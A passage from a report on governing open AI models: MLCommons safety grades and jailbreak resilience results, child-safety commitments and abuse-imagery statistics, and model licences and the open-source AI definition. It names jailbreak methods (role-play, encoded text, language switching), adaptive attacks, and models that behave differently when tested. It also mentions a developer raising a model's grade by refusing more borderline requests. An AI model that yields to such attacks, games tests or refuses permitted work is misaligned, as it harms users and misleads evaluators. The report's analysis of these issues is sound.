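The drawback is that grades from different dates are hard to compare. MLCommons ties each official score to a version of the benchmark, and developers who publish results from a retired version must label them obsolete. These rules should prevent most confusion if the version number changes whenever the reference models do.

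MLCommons expects the reference to improve over time, which would raise the bar, but it does not appear to have announced an update or set a date for one. In June 2026 it still published the same cut-offs, and there is no public evidence that the bar has risen. If the reference's rate ever fell to 0.2%, any system at half that rate would already qualify as Excellent, and the Very Good grade would disappear.

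### Published grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives version 1.0 grades for 15 systems, all from 2024. None was Excellent.

| Grade | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B with moderation, Mistral Large with moderation |
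| Fair | None | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
| Poor | None | OLMo 7B |

Open-weight models could match closed ones on this test, at least in the form their developers released. OLMo's low grade is weak evidence about the effect of openness, because MLCommons chose OLMo, an older model with less safety training, as a control to show that the test was hard.

Mistral's two models rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with an output filter, which people who download the weights can leave out. To account for this, MLCommons grades a complete system, including its settings and filters, and treats any modified version as new and untested, so a fine-tuned derivative does not inherit the original's grade. The rule is sound, but the grade applies only when people run the model as the developer intended. Finding out how the model behaves after deliberate retraining would require a separate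 test.

Google's Gemma 2 9B is small enough to count as accessible, and its grade of Very Good means it gave at most half as many violating answers as the reference. If MLCommons had based the reference on the better of the two accessible systems instead of the worse one, every other system's ratio would have at least doubled, and a typical Good would have become a Fair or worse. Using the worse score is defensible because it stops one unusually cautious model from setting the standard. But it is also a decision about how much harm to tolerate, and it affects the grades as much as years of progress in small models might.

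By May 2026 MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned Good or Very Good grades under normal conditions, and that every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts.

### The jailbreak results and the error rates

For the jailbreak draft, MLCommons tested 39 text models first with ordinary harmful prompts, then with jailbreak techniques such as role-play, encoded text and switching languages. It calls the drop in safety between the two tests the "Resilience Gap". A model that answers safely 80% of the time on ordinary prompts and 60% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points.

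MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade under attack. Of these, 29 fell by one grade and six by two, including five that went from Good to Poor. None was graded above Good. Under its policy for unfinished benchmarks, MLCommons does not name the systems, so a buyer cannot use the results to choose a model.

The charts also show how lenient a relative grade can be. The border between Very Good and Good is at 7.7% violating answers and the border between Good and Fair is at 23.1%, which implies a reference of about 15.4%. A system could therefore give violating answers to more than a fifth of the prompts and still be graded Good. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as both a "competitive" level of safety and the "minimum acceptable" one. A comparison with other models can show that a system is competitive, but it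 can't establish how much harm is acceptable.

Some of those violations may be false alarms. According to MLCommons, the draft's evaluator has a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. On the usual definitions, the evaluator would miss about one in six harmful answers and wrongly flag almost three in ten harmless ones. Even a perfectly safe system would then score 29.7% and get a Fair, yet three systems scored 7.7% or less on the ordinary prompts. The rates probably come from a sample with many difficult answers, or MLCommons defines them differently. MLCommons considers them too high for high-stakes decisions.

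False alarms that affect both the tested system and the reference system push the ratio of their scores towards 1, which hides real differences. Ghosh and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that false alarms matter less than they seem to because they also affect the reference. Suppose a system truly gives 0.5% violating answers and the reference gives 2%, a ratio of 0.25 and a clear Very Good. If the evaluator catches all of these but also flags 2% of harmless answers, the measured rates become about 2.5% and 4%. The ratio is then about 0.63, and the system gets only a Good.

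MLCommons also replies that the large number of prompts limits the effect of wrong verdicts. More prompts reduce random error, but they don't correct for an evaluator that errs in one direction. Ghosh and colleagues themselves warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

### Everyday hazards and catastrophic ones

AILuminate mainly tests whether a chatbot refuses ordinary harmful requests. Weapons of mass destruction are one of its twelve categories, and hacking falls under non-violent crimes, along with fraud, theft and drug offences. MLCommons does not measure what a model could do for a skilled attacker, which AISI's simulated networks were built to test.

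The overall score also gives every violation the same weight. A system that gave unacceptable help on 100 of the 1,000 weapons prompts and answered everything else safely would score 0.8% overall, earning a Very Good against a reference of 2%. MLCommons publishes a separate grade for each hazard, which would expose the problem, but a busy purchaser may look only at the overall grade.

Other organisations now test the more dangerous cases directly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt, which may run over several messages, gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026 it reported chemical-weapons rates of 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

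AILuminate uses single prompts, and an early study for MLCommons suggests that these miss many of the failures that adaptive attacks can find. The French company PRISM Eval built a tool that adapts its attacks to a particular model. The success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment.

A chatbot could also earn an Excellent by refusing every request. MLCommons acknowledges this but thinks such systems are rare, which is probably true of commercial products. Milder overcaution is a more realistic concern, because a developer can improve a model's grade by making it refuse more borderline questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also scores how often models answer harmless requests on the same subjects. The index tests open-weight models without added safety filters to imitate a motivated misuser,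 who could also retrain them.

### Tuning to the test, and who pays for it

Any well-known benchmark gives developers a reason to improve their scores without improving safety. MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice prompts. It also forbids them from tuning a system to selectively refuse the tested topics, and a developer that breaks this rule can be banned permanently. The hidden prompts are a further check, because a system that has only memorised the practice set should do worse on them.

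Developers can still practise for the benchmark, because MLCommons offers an online practice test that uses the same private evaluators as the official one. According to the version 1.0 paper, MLCommons had not adopted a strict limit on the number of evaluations. Testing a closed model normally means sending prompts to the developer's own servers, and the paper recognises the risk that the developer could record them. With open-weight models, MLCommons can keep the prompts private by running the models on its own machines.

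A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem in an analysis of eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. The analysis found that much of the variation between models was explained by three traits: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. If AILuminate follows the same pattern, its twelve hazard grades may contain less independent information than their number suggests.

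Another concern is MLCommons's funding, because its sponsors and members include companies whose models it grades. It is a non-profit under the American tax category for business associations. For version 1.0, sponsors could choose to have their systems included in the published results. MLCommons replies that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that outside suppliers write the prompts, and that companies have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat.

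These answers deal reasonably well with favouritism, because competitors sit in the same working group and each would object to a test that favoured another. They are less convincing about leniency, because all the developers gain if a grade of Good is easy to reach. Nothing suggests that members have weakened the grades on purpose, but an independent review of the cut-offs would be more reassuring than a statement about directors' duties.

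### Use by buyers and standards bodies

MLCommons (2026) announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program in February, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme would turn benchmark results into a simple risk label for purchasing decisions and offer developers tests to run before release. MLCommons invites companies to refer to AILuminate when they assess suppliers. It has not published how many do, and no law appears to require a particular grade.

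For open-weight models, a label would be most useful to a business that runs the original version with the recommended filters. A buyer of a product built on an altered model would need a new test, and would first have to know that someone had altered the model. The House chairs' proposed bill of materials is meant to give buyers that information.

The benchmark has made more progress with formal standards. MLCommons says that two ISO standards on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. MLCommons is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8, on how to assess systems that generate text, and ISO listed a working-group draft of that standard in June 2026. The citations could make AILuminate an obvious choice for an auditor who needs evidence, though they do not oblige anyone to use it.

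MLCommons sees the two kinds of standard as complementary. ISO sets broad objectives that change slowly, and a benchmark turns them into measurements that can change quickly. This division of labour is sensible for open-weight models, provided that someone updates the measurements.

MLCommons compares its work to crash-test ratings for cars, and notes that five-star cars went from a negligible share of sales to more than 86% in one large market. That increase shows that manufacturers respond to ratings, but a drop in deaths and injuries would be stronger evidence that ratings improve safety. There appears to be no comparable evidence about harm for AILuminate.

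## Child-safety commitments and open image models

AILuminate's published grades cover text, but the clearest harm open models have already caused involves images. People use these models to make sexual abuse imagery of children, some of it showing real children. A British hotline counts the AI-generated material it finds. Researchers can therefore compare a voluntary standard with a measure of the harm, which they could not do in any of the earlier cases.

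### The LAION-5B finding

In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image models such as Stable Diffusion. The group reported in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that the dataset included known abuse images from a wide range of sources. The researchers counted 3,226 suspected instances, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

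The dataset covered more than five billion images (Bloomberg Law, *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says*, 2023), so about one in every five million was a confirmed abuse image. A developer who looked through 10,000 random entries would have had roughly a 1 in 500 chance of finding one. Only automated checks against lists of known abuse images could have found them reliably, and the developers who used the dataset could have run these checks before training.

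LAION, the non-profit that built the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023. It put the dataset back online in August 2024 with thousands of links removed, as reported in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The cleaning protects only models trained on the new version, and nobody can recall the published weights of models trained on the old one.

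Removing abusive images from training data also only partly solves the problem. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) points out that some models can produce such images even if their training data contained none, by combining concepts they learned separately.

### Nine commitments in three stages

Work on a shared standard had started before the Stanford finding. In July 2023 Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools for detecting abuse material, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology, set up a working group with representatives of leading AI companies to agree on and endorse measures, according to their *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. On 23 April 2024, Thorn (2024) announced the resulting commitments from Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The later list of signatories also includes Amazon and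 Invoke, which makes image-generation software.

The Safety by Design principles have three stages, each with three commitments:

| Stage | What it asks of developers | What it asks of hosting platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Keep abuse material out of training data and report any they find; test models for the ability to produce it, within the law; make generated images traceable | Little, unless they train models or generate images themselves |
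| Deploy | Block and report abuse on their own services; assess their models and add safeguards before hosting them; describe their child-safety measures in the documentation | Minimise the hosting of models that generate abuse imagery; set clear rules against such models; let users report them |
| Maintain | Remove abusive models and services from their platforms and search results; invest in research; fight abuse material on their platforms | The same |

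Like the Partnership on AI's guidance, the principles assign duties to several parties along the value chain. They do not bar open release or specify any test result that would require a developer to withhold a model. The closest thing to a limit is the duty to assess models before hosting them, but each company decides which assessments are adequate. Meta (2024) further qualified its commitment, saying it would apply the principles "as appropriate".

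Hugging Face is the most important non-signatory, although Thorn names it on the cover of *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the longer paper behind the principles. Black Forest Labs, which publishes some of the leading open image models, has not signed either, and no Chinese developer has.

### What signatories reported

Civitai, Invoke and the film-effects company Metaphysic at first reported every few months. The first annual report, by Portnoff and Simpson of Thorn, covers all 11 signatories from April 2024 to April 2025. The companies supplied the information, and Thorn did not verify it.

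| Organisation | Role in open models | Reported action | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Releases image models | Supplied its own transparency report | Thorn published no comparison with its commitments |
| Mistral AI | Releases language models | Filters training data; tests new models before hosting them | No measures in its open models to deter abusive requests |
| Meta | Releases the Llama language models and research models | Filters training data; tests models as far as the law allows | Thorn published no comparison for development or deployment |
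| Civitai | Hosts image models made by others | Screens requests and images on its own servers; removes models that users report | No assessment of models before hosting them |
| Invoke | Offers open-source software and a hosted service for image generation | Blocks models on a list that Thorn maintains | No way for users of the open-source version to report abusive models |
| Hugging Face | Hosts models made by others | Not a signatory | Not a signatory |

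Thorn compared a company's actions with its promises only if the company agreed, so judging companies by the number of gaps listed would penalise the more open ones. Civitai has a long list of gaps partly because it accepted the comparison, while Meta's entries on development and deployment list none because Thorn published no comparison there.

Civitai added some safeguards while reporting regularly on its progress, but it did not close two gaps in model testing. In July 2024 it was not testing new models for their ability to produce abuse imagery before hosting them, and it had not assessed the models already on its site. In October it reported no further progress, citing other priorities. Thorn (2025) records that by January 2025 Civitai had begun screening images generated on its servers and had banned workflows for "nudifying" people. By April it was also showing warnings to users who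 made abusive requests, but it still was not testing new models before hosting them and had not assessed the existing ones.

Those were the most important gaps for open models, because Civitai's screening does not cover downloaded copies. Civitai told Thorn that it lacked the technology and hardware to assess every model automatically, and that relying on user reports might delay finding dangerous ones. It had removed 282 models after finding that they could produce abuse imagery, and reinstated 15 with safeguards. It expected to launch a trial automated assessment system later in 2025.

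Portnoff and Simpson also note that Civitai still hosted an early open image model and its derivatives without the safeguards Civitai had promised. Researchers had confirmed in 2023 that the model could produce abuse imagery, and offenders were still using it widely in late 2024. Civitai had added protections to one series of models on its own servers and was testing whether it could extend them.

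According to its entry, Mistral AI releases new models in steps, starting with 5% of its cloud service's users and watching the results. This is sensible for a hosted model, but it doesn't show what people do with downloaded copies, for which Mistral relies on user reports. Mistral also bought image generation from Black Forest Labs and had not confirmed what child-safety measures that company used. So a signatory can offer a product built on a model whose developer never made the commitments.

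Google said that in 2025 it found instances of abuse material in datasets before training on them and reported these to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), but it did not publish how many it found. LAION-5B had needed this kind of check. Google also applied similar filters to Gemma, its open-weight model family.

### Counts of blocked requests

Several companies reported how many abusive requests they had detected since joining:

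| Reporting date | Civitai | Invoke |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 120,000 | 73 |
| January 2025 | More than 252,000 | 2,822 |
| First annual report | 338,292 | 3,302 |

Invoke's total grew almost fortyfold between the first two reports. In the same period, Invoke replaced an outside company's monitoring tool with its own. More people may have tried to misuse the service, but better detection probably explains much of an increase that large. Civitai's figures are uncertain for the same reason, since a high count can mean that a safeguard works, that abuse is rising, or both.

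The figures also leave out models run on people's own machines, the use that matters most for open models. Invoke's figures all come from its hosted service, because it collects no data from people who run its open-source version themselves. Civitai's count likewise covers what people type on its website. If an offender switched from a hosted service to a downloaded model, the number of blocked requests would fall without any reduction in harm.

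Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, concludes that the approach is effective when companies apply it rigorously. As evidence, it cites hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts, hundreds of removed models and millions of warnings, which are worthwhile but measure effort rather than effectiveness. The summary also acknowledges that hardly any open releases had adopted ways of tracing generated images. Thorn describes hosting and search as "untapped chokepoints" because platforms did not consistently assess models before offering them.

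Thorn also has an interest in the outcome, because it recommends specialised detection tools and supplies some itself, including to OpenAI. The recommendation is reasonable, since a general filter for adult content can miss signs specific to child abuse. An independent reviewer would still be better placed to judge which tools signatories need.

### Testing without breaking the law

Meta reported a legal obstacle to the commitment to test models: US federal law prohibits creating abuse material, even in a safety test. Developers can test for other harmful outputs by trying to generate them, but here they have to rely on indirect evidence. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues argue in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that much existing safety research rests on assumptions that do not fit these legal and ethical constraints. They list 15 open problems, from assembling datasets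 to maintaining models after release.

Britain has begun to remove this obstacle. In November 2025 the government introduced measures that would let it authorise a small number of organisations, such as developers and charities, to test models under strict conditions. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the institute will help the Home Office design safeguards for this testing. Standards bodies can then ask for direct evidence that they could not lawfully have requested before. A pass would still apply only to the original version of a model, and AISI expects offenders to keep misusing models after release, particularly those that run locally.

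AISI and Thorn also published a safety protocol for developers and hosting platforms in December 2025. Thorn (2025) presents it as an expansion of Safety by Design with new practices for newer forms of abuse. It is the closest thing to a second version of the principles, which were published 20 months earlier. Neither organisation set a date for another revision, though AISI promised to keep refining the protocol.

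### The unfinished IEEE standard

Thorn wanted a formal standard so that outside auditors could check companies against it. It chose IEEE, the engineering association whose standards include Wi-Fi. The IEEE Standards Association's project page shows that IEEE authorised the work on 21 March 2024, a month before the companies announced their commitments. Michael Simpson, who co-wrote Thorn's annual report, chairs the working group.

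The draft, P3462, covers the development, deployment and maintenance of all models, open or closed. It is a "recommended practice", which IEEE defines as advice on preferred methods, not mandatory requirements. A company could adopt it voluntarily, and a regulator or customer could ask a company to follow it.

In September 2025 the working group voted to send the draft to ballot, the stage at which a wider group votes and comments. The standard was still unfinished a year later. IEEE SA's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* listed it as a project in July 2026, and it was not among the new standards in IEEE SA's (2026) published approvals for June, July and September. By then the process had taken almost 30 months, close to the three years an ISO standard usually takes. The extra scrutiny may improve the text, but until the standard is finished, auditors have only the voluntary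 principles and the protocol to work from.

The principles have still had some influence. Runway, a video-generation company that isn't listed as a signatory, describes its approach as closely aligned with them in *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026). Thorn also claims some credit for the EU code treating abuse material as a systemic risk, though that part of the code generally doesn't cover small image models.

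### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds abuse material online and works to have it removed. It publishes several measures of AI-generated material:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-generated images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 | More than in all of 2025 |
| AI-generated videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | No figure found |
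| Reports containing realistic AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | No figure found |
| Children's reports of images of themselves that they believed to be faked | Not recorded | 397 | 420 |

IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives the 2025 total and reports it as a 14% rise. The 2024 total is calculated from those figures. Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* gives the video counts, and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the report counts.

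The problem grew by 14%, by 154% or 260-fold in a single year, depending on the measure. The measures differ because one report can contain many images and because video started from almost nothing. If the totals for both years use the same categories, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,030 to 4,586, while videos rose steeply. Offenders may have moved to video as the tools improved, so it would be a mistake to credit the principles with the fall in still images.

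The totals also depend on where analysts look. AISI cites an IWF finding of 3,512 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in one month, about half the total for all of 2024. Including or excluding a single forum could therefore change the yearly trend.

Reports from children are a more direct sign of harm. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* shows that children reported more suspected fakes in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Children have been able to mark an image as faked only since 2025, so part of the increase may reflect greater use of the new option. Some of the images did not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even so, the children who made these reports believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them, and they asked for help.

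AI-generated material is still a small part of what the IWF handles. The 491 reports are equal to about 0.16% of the 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds in the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. None of the published totals separates images made with open models from those made with closed ones.

### Payment companies and criminal law

Some of the largest changes at Civitai resulted from pressures other than the principles. In spring 2025, payment companies pressed Civitai over sexual content and it tightened its rules, but its card processor still withdrew in May. Within days, Civitai banned models and images that depict real people, citing new legislation and payment companies' demands. The ban covered adults as well as children, and it removed tools for imitating particular people that the platform had hosted for years.

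Payment companies can press a commercial website to act quickly because it needs income. They did not have to negotiate a text with anyone, and Civitai had weeks to respond. By contrast, it had left gaps in its model testing open through nine months of progress reports. However, a payment company answers to no working group, need not publish its criteria and may also cut off lawful material. It also cannot put this pressure on a site that offers free downloads and takes no payments.

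New laws added to the pressure. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In Britain, making or possessing child abuse imagery was already illegal, however it was produced. In 2025 the government proposed a separate offence of possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to make such imagery, which would apply to a specialised model even before anyone had used it. In July 2025 Civitai blocked British users because of the Online Safety Act's requirements.

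Law also explains some of what signatories did under the principles, including when they acted. Mistral AI told Thorn that it was waiting for the final details of the EU AI Act before taking some of the steps listed in the voluntary commitment, namely adding child-safety information to its model documentation and settling its approach to testing and tracing.

The measures that depend directly on Thorn's work are the easiest to credit to the standard. Invoke blocks known abusive models using Thorn's list, and Metaphysic documents its models with a template from the paper behind the principles. Regular reporting also revealed that Civitai did not assess models before hosting them. It is much harder to tell whether any of this reduced the amount of abuse imagery. The IWF's total rose after the companies made their commitments, but it might have risen faster otherwise, and there is no similar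 group of companies without commitments to compare them with.

Thorn wants companies and hotlines to record whether an image is AI-generated, altered or unaltered, along with any information they have about the model. Investigators often won't be able to identify the model, especially if someone ran it privately. But even partial records would help show whether new abuse imagery comes mainly from models that signatories released after April 2024 or from older models, which were released too early for the principles to affect.

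## Model licences and the definition of open-source AI

Stable Diffusion, one of the image models trained on LAION-5B, came out in 2022 under a licence that forbade using it to exploit or harm minors. Offenders used the model to make abuse imagery anyway. The licence was adapted from one that BigScience, a volunteer research project, had written a few months earlier for a language model. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI that rules out lists of forbidden uses. Large communities produced both the BigScience licence and the OSI definition, but no licence can satisfy both standards.

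### The BigScience licence

More than 1,000 volunteer researchers took part in BigScience between May 2021 and July 2022. They used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that generates text in 46 human languages. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) describes three documents the project wrote to complement one another. An ethical charter stated the group's values, a model card described what BLOOM could do and where it failed, and a licence turned both into legal terms.

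The idea for the licence came from *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which proposed that developers use ordinary licensing law to forbid harmful uses but recognised that such terms would be hard to enforce. BigScience based its restrictions on the model card, participants' opinions and the draft EU AI Act, according to an account published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The project formally sought consensus on its charter, but the licence seems to have been developed more loosely. A project member described it as the product of several conversations among many participants. The figure of 1,000 is therefore the number of people who joined the project, not the number who agreed to the licence.

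BLOOM's licence, dated 19 May 2022, forbids 13 uses. Some are malicious, such as exploiting minors, harassing or impersonating people, and spreading false information to harm others. The model was too unreliable for other uses on the list, such as giving medical advice, making fully automated decisions about someone's legal rights, or predicting who will commit a crime. The list does not name weapons or hacking, though it bans any use that breaks the law.

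Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a derivative can choose their own terms, but they must include the same restrictions "as an enforceable provision" and tell the next users about them. Under the licence, derivatives include new models trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it. Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM for customer service, a hobbyist merges the result with another model, and a third party builds an app on the merged version. Each of them has to restate the restrictions, and if the hobbyist forgets, the app builder may never learn about them.

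In another clause, BigScience reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. It cannot enforce either part on copies that people run privately.

BigScience also invited comments on the licence after releasing it. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public thread opened by project member yjernite, a researcher objected to the ban on publishing machine-written text without labelling it as such. He works on hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship, and the method fails if the text is labelled. The project promised to discuss the point. The ban was meant to stop covert propaganda, and the case shows how a list of forbidden uses can also prohibit a legitimate one that its drafters had not considered.

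### How the licence spread

The RAIL Initiative, which promotes responsible AI licences (RAIL), helped write the BLOOM licence. It then worked with BigScience on a version for any kind of model, which the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes as almost unchanged from the BLOOM licence. Stable Diffusion's developers did the most to spread the BLOOM licence by adapting it for their own model.

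McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted these licences on Hugging Face, and McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, repeated the exercise:

| Date | Models with a responsible AI licence | Share of models that have any licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
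| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

The last count is the percentage multiplied by the roughly 650,000 licensed models in the 2025 sample. It appears to include a wider set of licences, such as those for Meta's Llama, so the real fall in share was probably larger. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, but while the number of models rose, their share fell. In 2025, 61.5% of licensed models used conventional open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT.

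In January 2024, image generators were the most common type of model under these licences. Many were presumably derivatives of Stable Diffusion whose makers had kept its licence terms, as required. This is some evidence that developers who build directly on a model comply with that requirement, at least when the original model is famous.

The licence text also changed as it spread. McDuff and colleagues compared seven licences, sorted their 77 clauses into 22 kinds of restriction, and worried that so many variants would confuse users. They built an online tool that generates licences from standard clauses, and IEEE has since published a standard for such licences. BigCode, a later project that trained a model for writing software, added a useful requirement that anyone who shares an altered version also provide a model card at least as good as the original (*The BigCode Project Governance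 Card*, 2023).

Some developers have dropped these restrictions. DeepSeek released its V3 model with a list of forbidden uses, then released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Stable Diffusion's developers switched to an open-source licence and later back. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a custom licence, and Willison (2026) notes that the company consistently calls it "open weight" rather than "open source".

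### A definition that permits any use

OSI wanted to protect the distinction Moonshot observes. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists the four freedoms in OSI's definition: people must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The BLOOM licence does not grant the first freedom because it forbids certain uses, however harmful those uses are. OSI has long applied the same principle to software because it holds that a licence should not decide which activities are acceptable.

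According to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) began the work in 2022 and held five workshops around the world to adapt the four software freedoms to AI. It published drafts 0.0.5 to 0.0.9 between February and August 2024, a release candidate in early October, and version 1.0 on 28 October. It also held 21 public online meetings that year. Participants came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla and Creative Commons, among others, but they joined in a personal capacity, so their employers were not committed to the result.

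Four working groups each examined one real system: BLOOM, Llama 2, Pythia, and OpenCV, a software library for analysing images. Members voted on which components, such as training code or data, a developer would have to release for users to have the four freedoms. OSI then compared each component's votes with μ, the mean number of votes per component:

| Votes for a component | Result |
|---|---|
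| More than 2μ | Required |
| 1.5μ to 2μ | Likely required |
| 0.5μ to μ | Likely not required |
| Less than 0.5μ | Not required |

If the mean was 10 votes, a component needed at least 21 to count as required. This is an odd way to measure support, because each component's result depends on the votes for all the others. If every member had voted for every component, each would have received the mean number of votes, and none would have been required. For the same reason, fewer than half of the components could ever reach the top category. The formula ranks components by priority, so a low rank does not necessarily mean that members thought a component was unnecessary. The vote was only one input to OSI's final checklist of 17 components, as the groups also reviewed legal documents and wrote recommendations.

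The rule for approving the final text has a similar weakness. OSI required endorsements from at least five representatives of each of six groups: those who create AI systems, write licences, regulate, build on open models, use AI products, or are affected by them. This ensured some support from every group, but 30 endorsements would have been enough and objections were not counted, so approval could have meant either broad agreement or a deep split. OSI's board, which oversaw the process, called it "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair" (Open Source Initiative, 2024). In the same announcement, OSI's executive director acknowledged differing opinions and "the occasional heated exchange".

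### The compromise on training data

Most of the disagreement was about training data. Under the definition, a developer must release the weights and code but only has to describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Critics argued that data is to a model what source code is to a program, so nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without it. Supporters answered that developers often cannot lawfully publish their data because it contains personal information or other people's copyrighted work.

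Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla defended the compromise, arguing that a purer standard "that will not actually be met by any model builder" could backfire. This overstates the case, since a few groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI, do publish their training data. But Mozilla's 2026 survey found that even the weaker rule excludes nearly all prominent models. *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* (van Klinken, 2024) reports no material difference between the release candidate and the final text, despite the late criticism.

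The data rule may matter more for risk than the ban on use restrictions. If a developer describes its data properly, outsiders can check whether it filtered out material on biological weapons or images of child abuse. But the definition does not require filtering and contains no safety test, so a dangerous model could meet it.

When OSI checked existing models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed. BLOOM, one of the most openly developed models of its time, did not pass because its licence forbade certain uses. Its developers had released enough components that it would probably have passed with a different licence.

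The definition does not appear to have been revised since October 2024. OSI's board approved a committee to set rules for maintaining it, but the website still lists version 1.0 as current and gives no date for a review. Smith and colleagues describe the dispute over data as unresolved.

A graded scale avoids some of this conflict. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, from which OSI took its list of components, sorts releases into three classes. Class III covers the model and basic documentation, Class II adds the code for training and testing, and Class I adds the data. DeepSeek R1 was rated Class III in January 2025. With a scale, developers get credit for partial openness and users can see what a release includes, which a yes-or-no definition does not allow. Like the definition, though, the scale measures how much a developer has released and does not assess how dangerous the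 release is.

### What survives when people alter a model

A responsible AI licence depends on everyone in a chain of derived models restating its terms. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested whether people do this. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They then used a program to search each licence for restrictions on harmful use. In a sample of 200 licence texts, 96% of the texts the program flagged had such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the texts that had them.

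The team started from 1,916 original models with restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of alteration. The share that still showed the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps. On a curve with that half-life, the share left after h steps is

2^(−h ÷ 1.31)

which gives 59% after one step, 35% after two and 12% after four.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public records whether any restrictions applied to a model. This was possible for only 38% of models one step from the original, sometimes more than 50% at two to four steps, 26% at six and 9% at seven. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon", because fewer than one in five models can be checked from there on. The name makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since most derivatives are only a few steps from an original and 62% of those at the first step already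 fail the check. If the cut-off were 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would be one step.

The study shows that the public record of licence terms is incomplete, which makes enforcement harder, but it cannot show how often anyone breaks those terms. The terms may still apply in law when nobody restates them, and most people who leave a licence field blank are probably doing nothing harmful.

*Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines speech models for Central Kurdish that researchers had fine-tuned from weights licensed only for non-commercial use. Hugging Face provides licence fields for both the models and the dataset, but neither gave the source of the restriction, so a Kurdish developer who wants to build a product has to work out alone what is allowed.

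Xu and colleagues compared their results with PyPI, the main library of Python software, where packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. They scored licences from 0 for the most permissive to 1 for the strictest. From a starting score of 1, the average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. They conclude that the collapse is specific to how people reuse models. The contrast is suggestive, but the two measures differ, and both fell steeply at the first step.

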